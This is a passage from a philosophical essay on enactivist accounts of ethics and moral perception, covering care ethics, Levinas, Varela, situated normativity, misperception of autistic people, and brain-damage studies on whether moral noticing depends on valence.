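Van Grunsven bases her alternative on the idea that people in an interaction are participants, not observers. She draws on P. F. Strawson, who argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that we hold one another responsible through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that these attitudes come with taking part in human relationships. Pescador Canales and Mojica quote her view that in "genuine interaction" I see the other person as "someone to whom I am in some sense obligated to respond". On this view, being responsible mainly means using our capacities to respond well to the claims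 other people have on us because their lives are precarious.

This makes the assistant responsible again, but it relies heavily on the word "genuine". The widow's visitor follows every change in her mood and feels no obligation to her. If his visits are genuine interactions, a person can take part in one without seeing the other as someone he must respond to. If they aren't genuine because he feels no obligation, the definition of "genuine" already included obligation. Van Grunsven's formula also applies only while people are interacting, so it leaves open what the assistant owes Audrey after leaving the room.

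### Starting from someone else's need

Van Grunsven also draws on the ethics of care. Urban (2014) had earlier proposed an alliance between care ethics and enactivism in *Toward an expansion of an enactive ethics*. Care ethics began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Carol Gilligan disputed Lawrence Kohlberg's view that girls were morally immature if they reasoned in terms of relationships and feelings. Urban wanted enactive ethics to look beyond face-to-face pairs, and he thought the alliance was well suited to getting away from the widespread view of human autonomy as the self-determination of a rational individual. Loaiza (2019) developed the link further, toward an anthropology of caring. According to Pescador Canales and Mojica, enactivists and care ethicists agree that people are inherently vulnerable, that they make sense of the world and of ethics through interaction, and that feeling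 pervades this interaction.

Care ethicists have a fairly good account of how people come to be concerned for one another. The philosopher Nel Noddings takes as her model a parent who responds to a child's need because she wants to, without consulting a principle. *Caring animals and care ethics* reports the view that people need good care from their parents before they can become invested in anyone else's welfare. A baby depends completely on the people who look after it, and through their care it gradually develops a capacity for concern it wasn't born with. This fits enactivism, which holds that people's identities form through interaction.

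But the baby needs a parent who already cares, so the account describes how concern passes from one generation to the next but not how it began. Natural selection may explain its origin, because helpless young survive only if somebody looks after them. However, that explanation relies on the history of a parent's ancestors rather than on what she needs to stay alive, and she may live just as long if she ignores her crying baby.

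Noddings also recognises that this kind of care sometimes fails. *Engaging otherness* explains that a carer may be tired, or may find the other person unpleasant or even disgusting. Noddings thinks people then need "ethical caring", an effort to produce or restore natural caring. Audrey's assistant, who may have been at the end of a long shift, no longer wanted to look at Audrey, even though Audrey still needed her to.

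Care ethicists can say that the assistant ought to have looked, because they start by assuming that Audrey's need counts. *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* quotes the political theorist Joan Tronto, who describes an ethics that takes "the other's needs as a starting point for what must be done". Enactivists can also explain what Audrey's needs are and why she has them. But that explanation is just as useful to someone who wants to hurt her, because they could punish her by exploiting how badly she wants to see a face.

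### A demand that comes from the other person

Métais and Villalobos describe the gap between self-concern and ethics more directly than most enactivists do. In the enactive account, which follows Jonas, things have meaning for an organism because the organism could die. Métais and Villalobos contrast this with Emmanuel Levinas's view that ethical meaning comes from the possible death of someone else.

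According to Levinas, another person's face opposes me in a way that no rock does. A rock may be too hard for me to break, but it resists only my strength. I can see and touch a face as I can a rock, and I may be strong enough to kill the other person. But in meeting the face I meet the command not to kill, without having to work it out from a rule. Métais and Villalobos conclude that ethics, at its root, is "the I losing her primacy for the other".

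If a man is eating soup at a railway station, Levinas would say that he eats it because it is good soup, not to stay alive. When a hungry woman sits down opposite and looks at him, the soup tastes the same, but it becomes something he could give her. Métais and Villalobos call this change an "ethical switch", in which the bodily feeling that concerned only his own enjoyment comes to concern her as well. The switch requires that the woman be able to starve and that the man enjoy his soup, since otherwise giving it to her would be no sacrifice. They infer that only living bodies can have ethical experience.

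If they are right, the perceiver must have something at stake. The man's hunger doesn't create the woman's claim, but it gives him something to sacrifice. Yet many claims require almost no sacrifice. If I see a stranger drop her glove, telling her takes almost no effort, but she could fairly complain if I said nothing. So the fact that some claims require sacrifice doesn't show that a being must have something to lose to recognise a claim.

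Levinas does not have to derive the woman's claim from the man's self-concern, because he thinks the claim comes from her. As Métais and Villalobos recognise, an enactivist who adopts this view has to give up the idea that all value comes from an organism's struggle against its own death, since Levinas thinks enjoyment does not have survival as its purpose.

It is also hard to say what makes the claim real when the man doesn't experience it. Levinas allows that people can refuse the demand. If the woman's stare irritates the man, one could say he has felt the demand and resents it. But if he glances at her and feels nothing, his experience doesn't support the idea that he owes her anything. The same problem arises when people disagree about who can make such demands. In a 1986 interview, Levinas said he didn't know whether a snake has a face. Someone who wonders what he owes a snake needs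 a reason that doesn't depend on how it looks to him.

Pescador Canales and Mojica object to the emphasis on sacrifice. They think all participants in a genuine interaction must keep their autonomy, so ethics also includes taking care of oneself. If a daughter gives up her job, her friends and most of her sleep to nurse her father, her devotion may be admirable, but she also has a claim to some of her own life.

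### Changing another person for good

Pescador Canales and Mojica want to explain how moral norms differ from table manners and other social conventions. Dierckxsens reports that Andrés Segovia-Cuéllar also thinks enactivists need to draw this distinction more clearly. Pescador Canales and Mojica argue that moral norms govern, and sometimes constitute, the possibility of irrevocably changing another person's autonomy. By autonomy they mean, roughly, a person's possibilities for maintaining and developing who she is, which includes being a living body but may also include being a lawyer, a mother and a hiker. Slavery destroys such possibilities, while helping an old man onto a bus expands them because he can then visit his friends. At a minimum, people should avoid reducing one another's autonomy or their own, and at best they should increase it.

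Moral norms of this kind can exist only if people are precarious living beings, since otherwise nobody could harm them or help them to continue. People must also have language, which greatly expands what they can do to one another and lets them distinguish better ways of acting from worse ones. For example, a judge can upend the lives of a family she has never met by signing an eviction order.

Language also sustains shared practices that are older than any particular encounter. Pescador Canales and Mojica think these practices provide a standard by which people can be wrong even if everyone present is content. This helps explain how the widow's visitor wrongs her on afternoons they both enjoy. Practices also determine what counts as caring for autonomy, so communities can legitimately differ about, for example, consensual non-monogamy. But the basic requirement to care for autonomy applies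 everywhere, and no local practice can justify slavery or female genital cutting.

"Irrevocably" seems to be the wrong test for picking out moral norms. In the lunch scene, the joke about people who leave at five was unkind, even though it probably won't change the woman's life. A small humiliation might have lasting effects, but so might almost anything, including a remark about the weather that makes someone miss a train. The test may be better at identifying what is morally serious.

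A larger difficulty is explaining why anyone should care about other people's autonomy. Pescador Canales and Mojica argue that human beings strive to preserve life and need to belong to a community, so they have to take part in relationships, and that participants are responsible for one another. But needing a community gives a person reason to stay on good terms only with those whose goodwill she needs. A slaveholder can satisfy his need to belong among other slaveholders. Pescador Canales and Mojica themselves count an oppressive relationship as a social interaction, because the oppressed person may still be able to talk, move around and coordinate with the oppressor.

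They reject slaveholding societies because they take autonomous life to be an ultimate value. The verdict is right, but it doesn't follow from anyone's need to belong. They describe their argument accurately at the beginning of their paper, where they say they "postulate" care for autonomy as a minimum requirement.

They also deny that they face the problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". By "ought" they mean a practical ability to interact with others in a caring and respectful way. But someone can have this ability and decide not to use it. To criticise him for that, we have to say he ought to use it, and then "ought" can't just mean the ability.

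### Norms, values and moral attunement

Di Paolo and De Jaegher are more cautious in their contribution to the *Topoi* issue that Dierckxsens introduces. They say that enaction is not a theory of ethics. Ethical questions arise in particular situations that change and that people disagree about, and in their view no theory can settle them in advance. Enactivism can contribute to the foundations of ethics, for instance by explaining how people become who they are through what they do together.

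They borrow a distinction between norms and values from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who studied how individuals of all kinds, from crystals to societies, take shape. Norms concern what holds an existing arrangement together, while values concern how that arrangement could turn into another. An act's value comes from how it connects with other acts, past and future, including other people's, and from the possibilities it opens up or closes.

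Suppose nobody in a family contradicts the grandfather at dinner. This keeps dinner peaceful, so contradicting him breaks a norm. One evening his granddaughter tells him he is wrong. Her brother, who never says much, might speak up the following week, or everyone might start eating separately. Her remark has a different value in each case, although it broke the same norm. Her tone also matters, because a sneer might prevent the conversation that a milder remark would have started.

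Di Paolo and De Jaegher use the term "moral attunement" for the skill of sensing such possibilities and responding to them. It involves deliberation, feeling and timing, and people acquire it by taking part in situations rather than studying them from outside. They often develop it together. Researchers long treated autistic people mainly as objects of study. By organising and speaking for themselves, autistic people have drawn attention to what descriptions of autism as a deficit leave out. A researcher who listens to them can notice things she would otherwise have missed.

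The distinction gives enactivists a way to value change, which Barrett thought their norm of persistence couldn't provide. But opening up possibilities isn't always good. A gang that recruits a lonely boy may give him friends, money and skills, and connect what he does with what many others do. Simondon could answer that the gang's robberies close off possibilities for its victims. He suggests that an immoral act destroys the significance of other acts, and a robbery may well do that. But we still have to compare the gang's gains with its victims' losses, which we can't do unless the victims already count.

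Di Paolo and De Jaegher call for protecting vulnerable people and breaking up patterns that hold oppressed people back. This assumes concern for others, but they never claimed to derive that concern from self-maintenance, so the assumption is less of a problem for them than for Pescador Canales and Mojica.

### Needing people without caring about them

Each of these accounts assumes concern for others at some point, for example through a parent who already cares or another person's face that already makes demands, rather than deriving it from an organism's concern for itself. An enactivist might still hope that concern for others grows out of mutual dependence, since people who need one another have reason to sustain one another.

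A fruit farmer might depend on seasonal workers from abroad to bring in his harvest. They need his wages and sleep in his caravans. He feeds them well enough to work, and he keeps their passports. His activities and theirs sustain each other, much like the processes in a cell. He also has to watch them closely, because a picker who collapses is no use to him. In enactive terms, a worker's exhaustion has negative valence for the farmer because his fruit will rot if she can't pick it, and he can stop thinking about her after the harvest.

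Their dependence is also unequal. The farmer can replace a worker more easily than she can find another job and somewhere to sleep, which lets him treat her worse. Participation may even make the arrangement seem normal to everyone involved. According to Dierckxsens, Michelle Maiese draws on Sally Haslanger to discuss how people can slip into oppressive practices simply by learning to coordinate with those around them. Maiese distinguishes social influences that enable people to think and act from those that narrow what they notice and stunt their moral understanding, though both kinds can be equally participatory.

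Thomas Nagel tried to connect self-concern with concern for others in a different way in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Applied to this case, his argument starts with how the farmer would react if somebody took his own passport. He would resent it, not just dislike it, and think the other person had a reason to give it back. Nagel argued that someone who thinks this about himself must accept that the same holds for anyone in his position. The farmer would then have to admit that his workers can demand their passports back.

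The farmer's vulnerability matters here because it gives him a complaint that he must also allow to others. But the argument starts from resentment, which already includes the idea that someone owes him something. An animal in a trap wants to get out, and perhaps feels no more than that. If the farmer also saw the loss of his passport only as something to fight against, and never as a wrong, Nagel could not show in this way that he was inconsistent. Nagel thought that such a man would be failing to see himself as one person among others who are equally real. To see himself that way, the farmer must have an understanding of other people that he doesn't get just by needing them.

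## How moral salience appears in skilled perception

Nagel's argument might lead the farmer to see his workers as equally real, but most people see others as real long before they meet any argument for it, and they respond to one another many times a day without deliberating. Varela's *Ethical Know-How*, a short book of lectures, is about this ordinary responsiveness.

In one of Varela's examples, he hears a crash in the street and goes to see if he can help. In another, he notices at the office that a topic is making the secretary uncomfortable, and he changes the subject with a joke. He contrasts these with reading about the war in Yugoslavia and then deciding to phone a friend to contribute to a relief campaign, a decision he could explain if asked. He accepts that both kinds of action are ethical, but thinks the first is much more common and that philosophers have wrongly dismissed it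 as reflex.

Heijmeskamp (2017), in *Ethical Know-How and the Ethical World*, adapts Varela's examples and grants that the person who runs toward the crash has a reason, namely that someone may be hurt. He denies only that the helper first thinks about this reason and then acts on it.

### A missing wallet

In another of Varela's examples, he is strolling to meet someone when he reaches into his pocket and finds his wallet missing. He stops, confused, then realises he must have left it in the shop where he bought cigarettes. Now he is worried and wants to get back quickly, and he hardly notices the trees or the people he passes.

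Varela uses "microidentity" for a person's readiness to act in a particular kind of situation, and "microworld" for the situation as it appears to someone with that readiness. When a man strolls down a street and then hurries back along it to a shop, different things stand out to him each way. He might well stop for a child crying in a doorway while strolling, but walk straight past while hurrying back.

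A breakdown is the moment when one readiness gives way to another. Most breakdowns are small, like the one between finishing lunch and sitting down at a desk. In a familiar microworld, people don't have to think about how to hold a fork or when to pause in a conversation, but they may have to in a foreign country, where they are beginners again. Varela thinks deliberation belongs in breakdowns, where it helps people until they can cope without it.

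He supports this picture with experiments on perception. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them see only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked around, pulling others in a basket, so both groups had much the same things to look at. When the researchers released them some weeks later, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, but those that had ridden bumped into things as if they were blind. The experiment is good evidence that seeing depends on practice in moving. It doesn't show that people need comparable practice to see a secretary's discomfort, though that is a plausible extrapolation.

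### Dreyfus's expert and Mencius's child at the well

Varela's model of skill comes largely from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In Dreyfus's account, a novice at driving or chess follows a teacher's rules. With practice she relies on them less, until as an expert she simply sees what to do, and stopping to reflect would get in her way. Dreyfus thought virtuous people were experts of this kind.

Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, finds three faults in this account. It leaves almost no room for deliberation and doesn't explain how people learn from one another. It also has no conception of the good, so it provides no way to distinguish practical wisdom from what Aristotle called cleverness, which a skilled criminal may also have. Ethical skill also starts differently from skill at chess. A child who has never felt sorry for anyone would have trouble understanding what a rule against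 cruelty was about, but a beginner can learn the rules of chess without any prior feeling for the pieces.

Varela drew on Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of about the fourth century BCE, for a different account of how ethical skill begins. Mencius imagines a man who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well. He says the man would feel compassion, and not because he wanted the parents' favour or his neighbours' praise, or because he disliked the child's cries. Mencius thinks everyone has this disposition, and that a good person has developed it with the help of three capacities, which Varela describes as extension, attention and intelligent awareness.

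Extension means carrying a response from a case where it is clearly right to others that resemble it. The *Mencius* tells of a king who spared an ox being led to sacrifice because he couldn't bear its frightened look, and had a sheep killed instead. Mencius tells him that he had seen the ox and not the sheep, and that someone who can feel for an ox has what he needs to care for his people. The king has to attend to his subjects closely enough to recognise that their situation resembles the ox's. Because no two situations are quite alike, extension also requires intelligent awareness to keep it from becoming a mechanical habit.

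Mencius also warns against the honest villager, who gets along with everyone and does nothing people could reproach. Varela uses him to illustrate behaviour that only looks virtuous. Actions that come from a desire for gain, habit or following rules may be right, but only those that come from extended and cultivated inclinations are fully ethical.

This fits badly with another of Varela's claims, that an ethical expert is simply someone who takes a full part in the life of a community. The honest villager meets this description. If his community despises some of its members, someone who participates in it with ease will probably despise them too. Varela can avoid this result only by allowing that the cultivated person sees more than the community has taught him to.

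### Compassion without a fixed self

Varela draws the rest of his account from Buddhism. He sees a person as a series of microidentities, each suited to its own situation, and concludes that no solid, central self has them. He finds support in neuroscience. In *Quel savoir pour l'éthique ?*, Meunier summarises the third lecture's claim that assemblies of neurons form briefly during each transition and then dissolve, and that no place in the brain serves as a centre. Varela calls the self "virtual", meaning that there is a pattern but no lasting thing behind it.

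Most of us live as if we had a solid self, and keep checking how each situation affects it. A man listening to a friend's bad news may be wondering whether he looks sympathetic enough. Varela thinks that when people learn first-hand, chiefly through meditation, that there is no solid self to protect, they check less and can attend more to whoever is in front of them, and compassion then arises by itself. According to Meunier, Varela holds that rules and injunctions can't produce this attitude, so people need disciplines that help them let go of self-centred habits.

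The conclusion about compassion doesn't follow from the claim about the self. Someone who became convinced that there are no lasting selves might decide that nobody's suffering matters very much. Forgetting oneself doesn't guarantee compassion either, since a pickpocket may be wholly absorbed in his work. Varela compares selfless action to the absorption of athletes, though he adds that the two differ greatly in scope. His claim about compassion is best read as a prediction about what a certain kind of training does to people, and he takes it from the Buddhist traditions that offer the training.

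This kind of compassion also differs from self-maintenance. Sugar matters to a bacterium because it helps keep that bacterium alive. Varela's compassionate person still digests food and avoids traffic, so she still maintains herself as an organism, but she is less preoccupied with who she is. Her concern for a friend doesn't serve her own survival the way the bacterium's attraction to sugar does. In Mencius's example, the man at the well isn't trying to relieve his own discomfort.

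Gallagher accepts this consequence. He says that Varela's notion of the good is compassion, which aims to end suffering, and that it comes from Buddhism. Daniel Hutto has objected that the enactive account of sense-making describes how agents operate but can't establish how they ought to. Gallagher thinks Varela avoids the objection because he draws his ethics from outside enactivism. Varela's ethics is therefore consistent with enactivism but doesn't rest on it, and Gallagher allows that it might be equally consistent with the theories of mind that enactivists reject.

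Gallagher also wants to restore deliberation, which he regards as a skill in its own right that includes knowing when to deliberate and with whom. Varela granted that every society needs rules, and somebody has to draw them up. A head teacher deciding how the school should handle bullying can't wait for the right response to come to her, because most of the children her decision will affect are not in the room.

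### A door that is too low

If skilled people don't compare what they do with a rule, they need some other way of telling that something is wrong. Erik Rietveld (2008), in "Situated Normativity", finds one in an example from Wittgenstein's lectures on aesthetics. An architect looks at a door he has designed and is dissatisfied. He has it made higher and higher until it looks right and the tension goes away. Rietveld calls the architect's dissatisfaction "directed discontent". The feeling is about the door and moves him to change it in a particular way, possibly before he can say what is wrong with it.

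Rietveld calls this ability to tell better from worse in a particular situation while acting unreflectively "situated normativity". His account explains how someone can be right or wrong without applying a rule. The architect's unease isn't correct merely because he feels it, since a badly trained architect might be happy with the low door. He learned to see this way by working among other people who build, and they can dispute what he sees.

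Ana's reaction at lunch resembles the architect's. The joke stopped being funny to her before she could have said why, and she may have felt drawn to respond, perhaps by changing the subject. But a host who can't stand tension might change the subject whenever two guests disagree, and feel better each time, even if one of them was looking forward to the argument. His discontent is directed and he is skilled at relieving it, yet in that case he has misread the situation. An architect's satisfaction with a door is a fairly good sign that the work is done, but someone responding to other people may be satisfied while things are still going badly for one of them.

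### How seeing people can be both easy and hard

People constantly see one another as moral subjects without effort, yet they also constantly fail to do so. Van Grunsven calls this a paradox, though not a logical one, since both observations are true. She thinks enactivists can explain it.

Her subway example includes many successes. Someone steps on a stranger's toe and apologises. As the doors close, a mother runs down the stairs with a child under one arm and a stroller under the other, and several people reach out to hold the doors. A man gives the mother his seat. No one has to infer that she is tired or wants to get on the train. But some passengers look at her disapprovingly.

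David Hume explained how easily people pick up on each other's feelings by comparing them to strings "equally wound up", so that one person's feeling sets off a similar one in another. He also noticed that this works best between people who are alike. Van Grunsven finds the description convincing but wants a different explanation, because people could not improve or be responsible for a mechanism that simply runs its course.

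She draws on Trip Glazer and Kristie Dotson to say that misreading someone is a moral failure only when it results from ignorance that does harm and comes from a predictable gap in the perceiver's knowledge. In one of Glazer's examples, a hiring committee takes a woman's calm confidence for contempt because of sexist expectations, and she doesn't get the job. Glazer also attributes such misreadings to not bothering to look properly and not knowing how a particular community expresses its feelings.

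The committee sees a woman with thoughts and feelings but misreads one of them, which Van Grunsven calls *particular* moral misperception. In *categorial* moral misperception, the perceiver fails to see someone as a minded person with a point of view at all. The passengers who look at their shoes while the four men sing for change fit neither kind, because their failure isn't one of perception.

### Hands that flap

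Van Grunsven's main example of both kinds is how non-autistic people see autistic people. Many autistic people "stim", for instance by rocking, humming or flapping their hands. Observers have often taken these movements for meaningless symptoms. In an interview study by Steven Kapp and colleagues (2019), several autistic adults said they flap their hands both when happy and when distressed. Two of them said that when they are happy, their hands are open and their arms out, as if waving, but when they are upset, they keep their arms down and closer to the body.

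An observer who mistakes happy flapping for distress still sees that it expresses a feeling, whereas one who sees only a symptom does not. Van Grunsven thinks the second error has had scientific backing from the theory that autistic people lack the mechanism for understanding minds, including, in some versions, their own. She quotes Walter Spitzer's description of an autistic person as "a dead soul in a living body".

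Two people's accounts are enough to refute the idea that flapping never expresses anything, but they can't establish a general code for reading hand movements, and Kapp and colleagues don't claim that they do. The adults in the study also said that other people's reactions made them feel angry, ashamed or confused. They said they tried to suppress their stims in public, even though stimming helped them cope when their surroundings became too intense.

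Van Grunsven's explanation starts in infancy, when children learn through interaction how to share pleasure, get attention and make contact again after losing it. They pick up a rhythm for taking turns and a sense of how much eye contact is normal. These habits make it easy for them to read people who have acquired similar ones, but hard to read someone with a different rhythm.

The difficulty goes both ways, since autistic people also find non-autistic people hard to understand. But van Grunsven points out an imbalance, because non-autistic people tend to treat their own style as the right one and to blame the autistic person when communication fails.

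Familiar places, like familiar habits, shape how people understand each other. A patient who knows how check-ups go sees at once what a doctor means by nodding toward the scales. Van Grunsven also quotes an autistic patient who used a portable device to communicate when speech was too slow. Some doctors were very good about it, but others became condescending and assumed that she couldn't have come without her parents. These doctors' knowledge of how patients normally behave at an appointment misled them about her.

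People can therefore improve their moral perception by changing their circumstances as well as their attention. A clinic could allow longer appointments, and engineers could design communication devices that convey tone of voice, so that users don't all sound the same. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example came to see better by looking again on her own, but the doctors might have looked hard at their patient for a long time and still needed somebody to tell them what they were seeing.

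### An insult or an invitation

Weichold and Candiotto (2023), in *Ethics of Sense-Making*, go further and argue that sense-making in general can be ethically better or worse. They use the term for the constant, embodied activity of interpreting our surroundings and our role in them, through which some things stand out as relevant and others don't. In one of their examples, a listener can take a possibly provocative remark either as an insult or as an invitation to a respectful discussion. Her choice affects her, the speaker and how they get along afterwards.

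Suppose a man says to a colleague in a meeting, "I wonder if you've thought about the cost." She may hear an insult and answer sharply, and he may then become as hostile as she took him to be. If she hears a question instead, they may have a useful conversation about the budget. In both cases, her response helps make her interpretation true. Weichold and Candiotto propose that holding people responsible for how they make sense of things is often helpful, because it makes change possible.

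Yet the more productive interpretation may be false. If the man has made such remarks for years, and only to women, he may well be belittling her. If she heard a friendly question every time, she would keep the peace but miss what he was doing. So an interpretation can be good for a relationship and still be an inaccurate perception of the other person. Unlike a standard of accuracy, a general demand for charitable listening also puts the greatest burden on those who hear the most insults.

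### Being wrong about what matters

All five members of the hiring committee mistakenly thought the candidate was contemptuous. They appointed someone they liked, the department has been happy ever since, and they might never discover their mistake. Van Grunsven has to say that they missed something, but they missed nothing if what matters in a situation is only what matters to the people perceiving it. Anyone who thinks that sense-making can be ethically worse therefore needs some standard besides the perceiver's own concerns.

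Shared practice is one possible answer, and it works well enough for Rietveld's architect. But the committee members' shared practice of judging candidates is part of the problem. The doctors' expectations were also standard in their profession.

Enactivists have a better answer in their account of valence. Valence is always relative to some system, but that system need not be the perceiver. When an autistic woman flaps her hands in distress, things are going badly for her whether or not anyone else notices. An observer who sees a meaningless tic is therefore wrong about her, even if he feels fine and all his friends agree with him. On this view, seeing a person well means being sensitive to how things are for her, and her own regulation of her life, including her habits and relationships, sets the standard.

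This answer also explains why such perception is hard, since what is good or bad for someone depends on how she is organised and on her habits, which may be quite unlike the observer's. It suggests that he can learn what is good or bad for her from how she responds to him. If he holds her hands still to calm her and she becomes more upset, her reaction counts against his interpretation. Van Grunsven describes interaction as a process in which each person must keep readjusting to the other.

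Interaction can also hide mistakes. If the committee treats the candidate coldly, she may become cold in return and seem to confirm its opinion of her. Van Grunsven quotes Thomas Fuchs and De Jaegher's remark that "there is no pregiven other", since people change as they interact. An enactivist can accept this and still hold that at each moment there is a fact about how the interview is going for the candidate, including how the committee has affected it. But then the committee can't rely only on how the conversation felt. It may need to hear from her later, or from other women who have been through the same interview.

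The answer covers what matters to the person perceived, but it doesn't yet explain why that should matter to the perceiver. By this standard, a man who befriends a widow for her savings sees her better than a clumsy friend does. To say what he lacks, an enactivist has to add that her concerns should count for her own sake. Varela took this idea from Buddhism, and Mencius drew it from the sight of a child about to fall into a well.

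## Whether noticing what matters morally depends on valence

Mencius thinks that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel compassion. It is less clear that a person must feel something in order to see that the child needs help. The claim that moral salience depends on valence could mean at least four things. Ana, who noticed at lunch that a joke had hurt a colleague, can illustrate them:

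- *Origin.* Nothing could have stood out to Ana as calling for a response if there had never been beings for whom things go well or badly.
- *Learning.* Ana could not have learned to notice such things unless things had gone well or badly for her.
- *Constitution.* Ana's noticing is itself a valenced state. The joke's going sour for her is how she sees that her colleague is hurt.
- *Maintenance.* Ana would gradually lose the skill if things stopped going well or badly for her.

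If only the origin reading is true, a perceiver without valence might still learn to notice what matters from people who have valence. The argument that trained models have no moral salience of their own therefore requires either the constitution reading or a version of the learning reading in which nothing can substitute for valence.

### What would count against each reading

A moral demand that had nothing to do with anyone's good would be a problem for the origin reading. Suppose the last living creature, as it dies, could destroy a mountain range that nobody will ever see. Some people think doing so would be wrong. If they are right, there could be something morally important to notice even in a world where nothing had ever gone well or badly for anyone. Experiments on people can't settle this, because people come from a world that has contained valence for a very long time.

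A person who had lacked valence since birth and still learned to notice other people's needs would refute the claim that this learning requires valence. No such person exists, so researchers study people who have lacked a particular feeling since early life. These studies can show only that noticing others' needs doesn't require that feeling.

The claims that valence constitutes moral noticing and that it only maintains it differ in how soon a loss of valence would have an effect. If noticing what matters morally is itself a valenced state, a woman who loses all valence stops noticing immediately. If valence only maintains the skill, she still notices at first but gets worse over the following years, like a pianist who has given up practising.

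A case of noticing what matters morally without valence would refute the claim that valence is part of such noticing, but one is hard to identify. A nurse at the end of a night shift may see at once which of five patients needs her, and say afterwards that she felt nothing. A defender of the claim can reply that she had a faint feeling and forgot it. Researchers could test that to some extent by measuring her skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, although it doesn't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal. The defender could also say that the nurse merely detected a need and didn't notice it in the relevant sense. If "merely detected" just means "noticed without valence", no evidence could count against this reply.

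### Brain damage in adults

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, for normal social emotions such as compassion and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people who suffered damage to this region on both sides of the brain as adults. All six had impaired skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician, using interviews and family reports, rated five of them as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as less impaired. Their intelligence was generally intact.

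The patients read 50 short scenarios and answered yes or no to whether they would do what each one described. Twelve healthy people and twelve people with brain damage elsewhere did the same task. The patients answered normally when the scenario had no moral content or when the harm was indirect, as in turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one.

Another 21 scenarios involved harming someone directly. In eight of these, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost everyone in the comparison groups said no, and so did all six patients. The other 13 were real dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

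Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms, which people with this kind of damage still know. Those norms are enough to reject abandoning a baby for convenience. When a norm against harming people conflicts with a norm of saving as many as possible, most people are also strongly averse to doing the harm themselves. The patients largely lacked this aversion.

This counts somewhat against constitution, since the patients recognised obvious wrongs without normal social emotion. But they didn't have to notice anything for themselves, because each scenario stated what was at stake and ended with a question about what to do. Ben, who carried on with his story at lunch, would probably also have answered well if the same situation had been described to him in writing.

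Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may still see clearly how terrible this is for the one. The result is therefore good evidence that feeling affects how people resolve conflicts between moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they need feeling to notice those considerations.

Later studies broadly support the effect of feeling on verdicts. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several in which patients with frontal head injuries or the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia were also more likely to approve of sacrificing one person. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients approved of the sacrifice less often than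 healthy people did, and their skin conductance showed more arousal.

One finding bears more directly on noticing. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, people with ventromedial damage tend to judge acts by their outcome and neglect the intention behind them. If a man loosens a rung on his neighbour's ladder to hurt him, but the neighbour happens not to use it, someone who judges only by the outcome will see little wrong. However, the review suggests that these patients have trouble considering anything beyond what is in front of them, which would affect much more than their moral perception.

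The patients had not lost valence altogether. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. People with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple appeal to altered emotional responsiveness therefore can't explain both results, and adds that the game involved real money whereas the dilemmas were hypothetical. Koenigs and colleagues had already proposed, more specifically, in their 2007 paper that the damage blunts social emotions but leaves people quick to anger when something frustrates them personally.

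If they are right, these patients care a great deal about their own misfortunes but rather little about other people's. Having something at stake oneself is therefore not enough for concern about others.

### Brain damage in infancy

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (2020) discusses two patients whom Anderson and colleagues described in 1999. One was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old, and the other had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and they scored normally on standard intelligence and memory tests.

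By the age of 20, the woman had repeatedly stolen from her family and from shops, and was dangerously insensitive to her own baby's needs. The man, aged 23, lied often, committed petty thefts and sometimes attacked people. Neither expressed guilt. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. People who suffer comparable damage as adults can usually still state the relevant rules and solve hypothetical social problems. Anderson's group had rarely seen them steal or become violent.

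Later work at the same university also suggests this. The University of Iowa's announcement *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* reports that people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged early in life more often endorsed self-serving actions that broke moral rules or harmed others. One thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss. The adult-onset patients in the 2007 experiment, by contrast, had rejected every clearly selfish harm.

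The comparison suggests that people need something this region provides to acquire moral understanding, and need it less to retain it. But there were only two patients, and the man's injury extended well beyond the ventromedial region. Both patients also failed a planning puzzle, and the woman had trouble working out a card-sorting rule from feedback. In a gambling task, both kept choosing cards that paid well immediately but led to larger losses in the long run. They may have missed moral lessons because they learned poorly from reward and punishment in general.

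An enactivist could welcome this explanation, because learning from punishment means learning from things going badly for oneself. Yet the patients do not seem to have lacked valence. The woman got into loud arguments, and the man ate large amounts of sugary and fatty food, so some things were apparently good or bad for them. But these experiences did not teach them what they teach most children. Anderson and colleagues speculated that different training or drugs might recruit other brain systems for social learning. If that worked, there would be more than one way to acquire moral understanding.

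The adult cases are a poor test of maintenance because the 2007 experiment didn't follow the patients over time. The patients still knew the norms, which counts against the idea that moral knowledge fades once social feeling is gone. But many people with such damage behave badly in daily life. If they stopped noticing other people's needs as soon as they were injured, that would fit constitution better than maintenance, but it would also fit the more modest view that feeling directs attention to what a person already knows how to recognise. Researchers would have to test the same people's noticing several times over the years to tell gradual decay from sudden loss.

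### Psychopathy and the teacher's permission

If children learn moral distinctions by feeling bad about other people's distress, someone who has never felt much of this should draw the distinctions badly. Psychopathy seems to offer a test. It is a group of personality traits, including callousness and a lack of guilt, that people have to different degrees.

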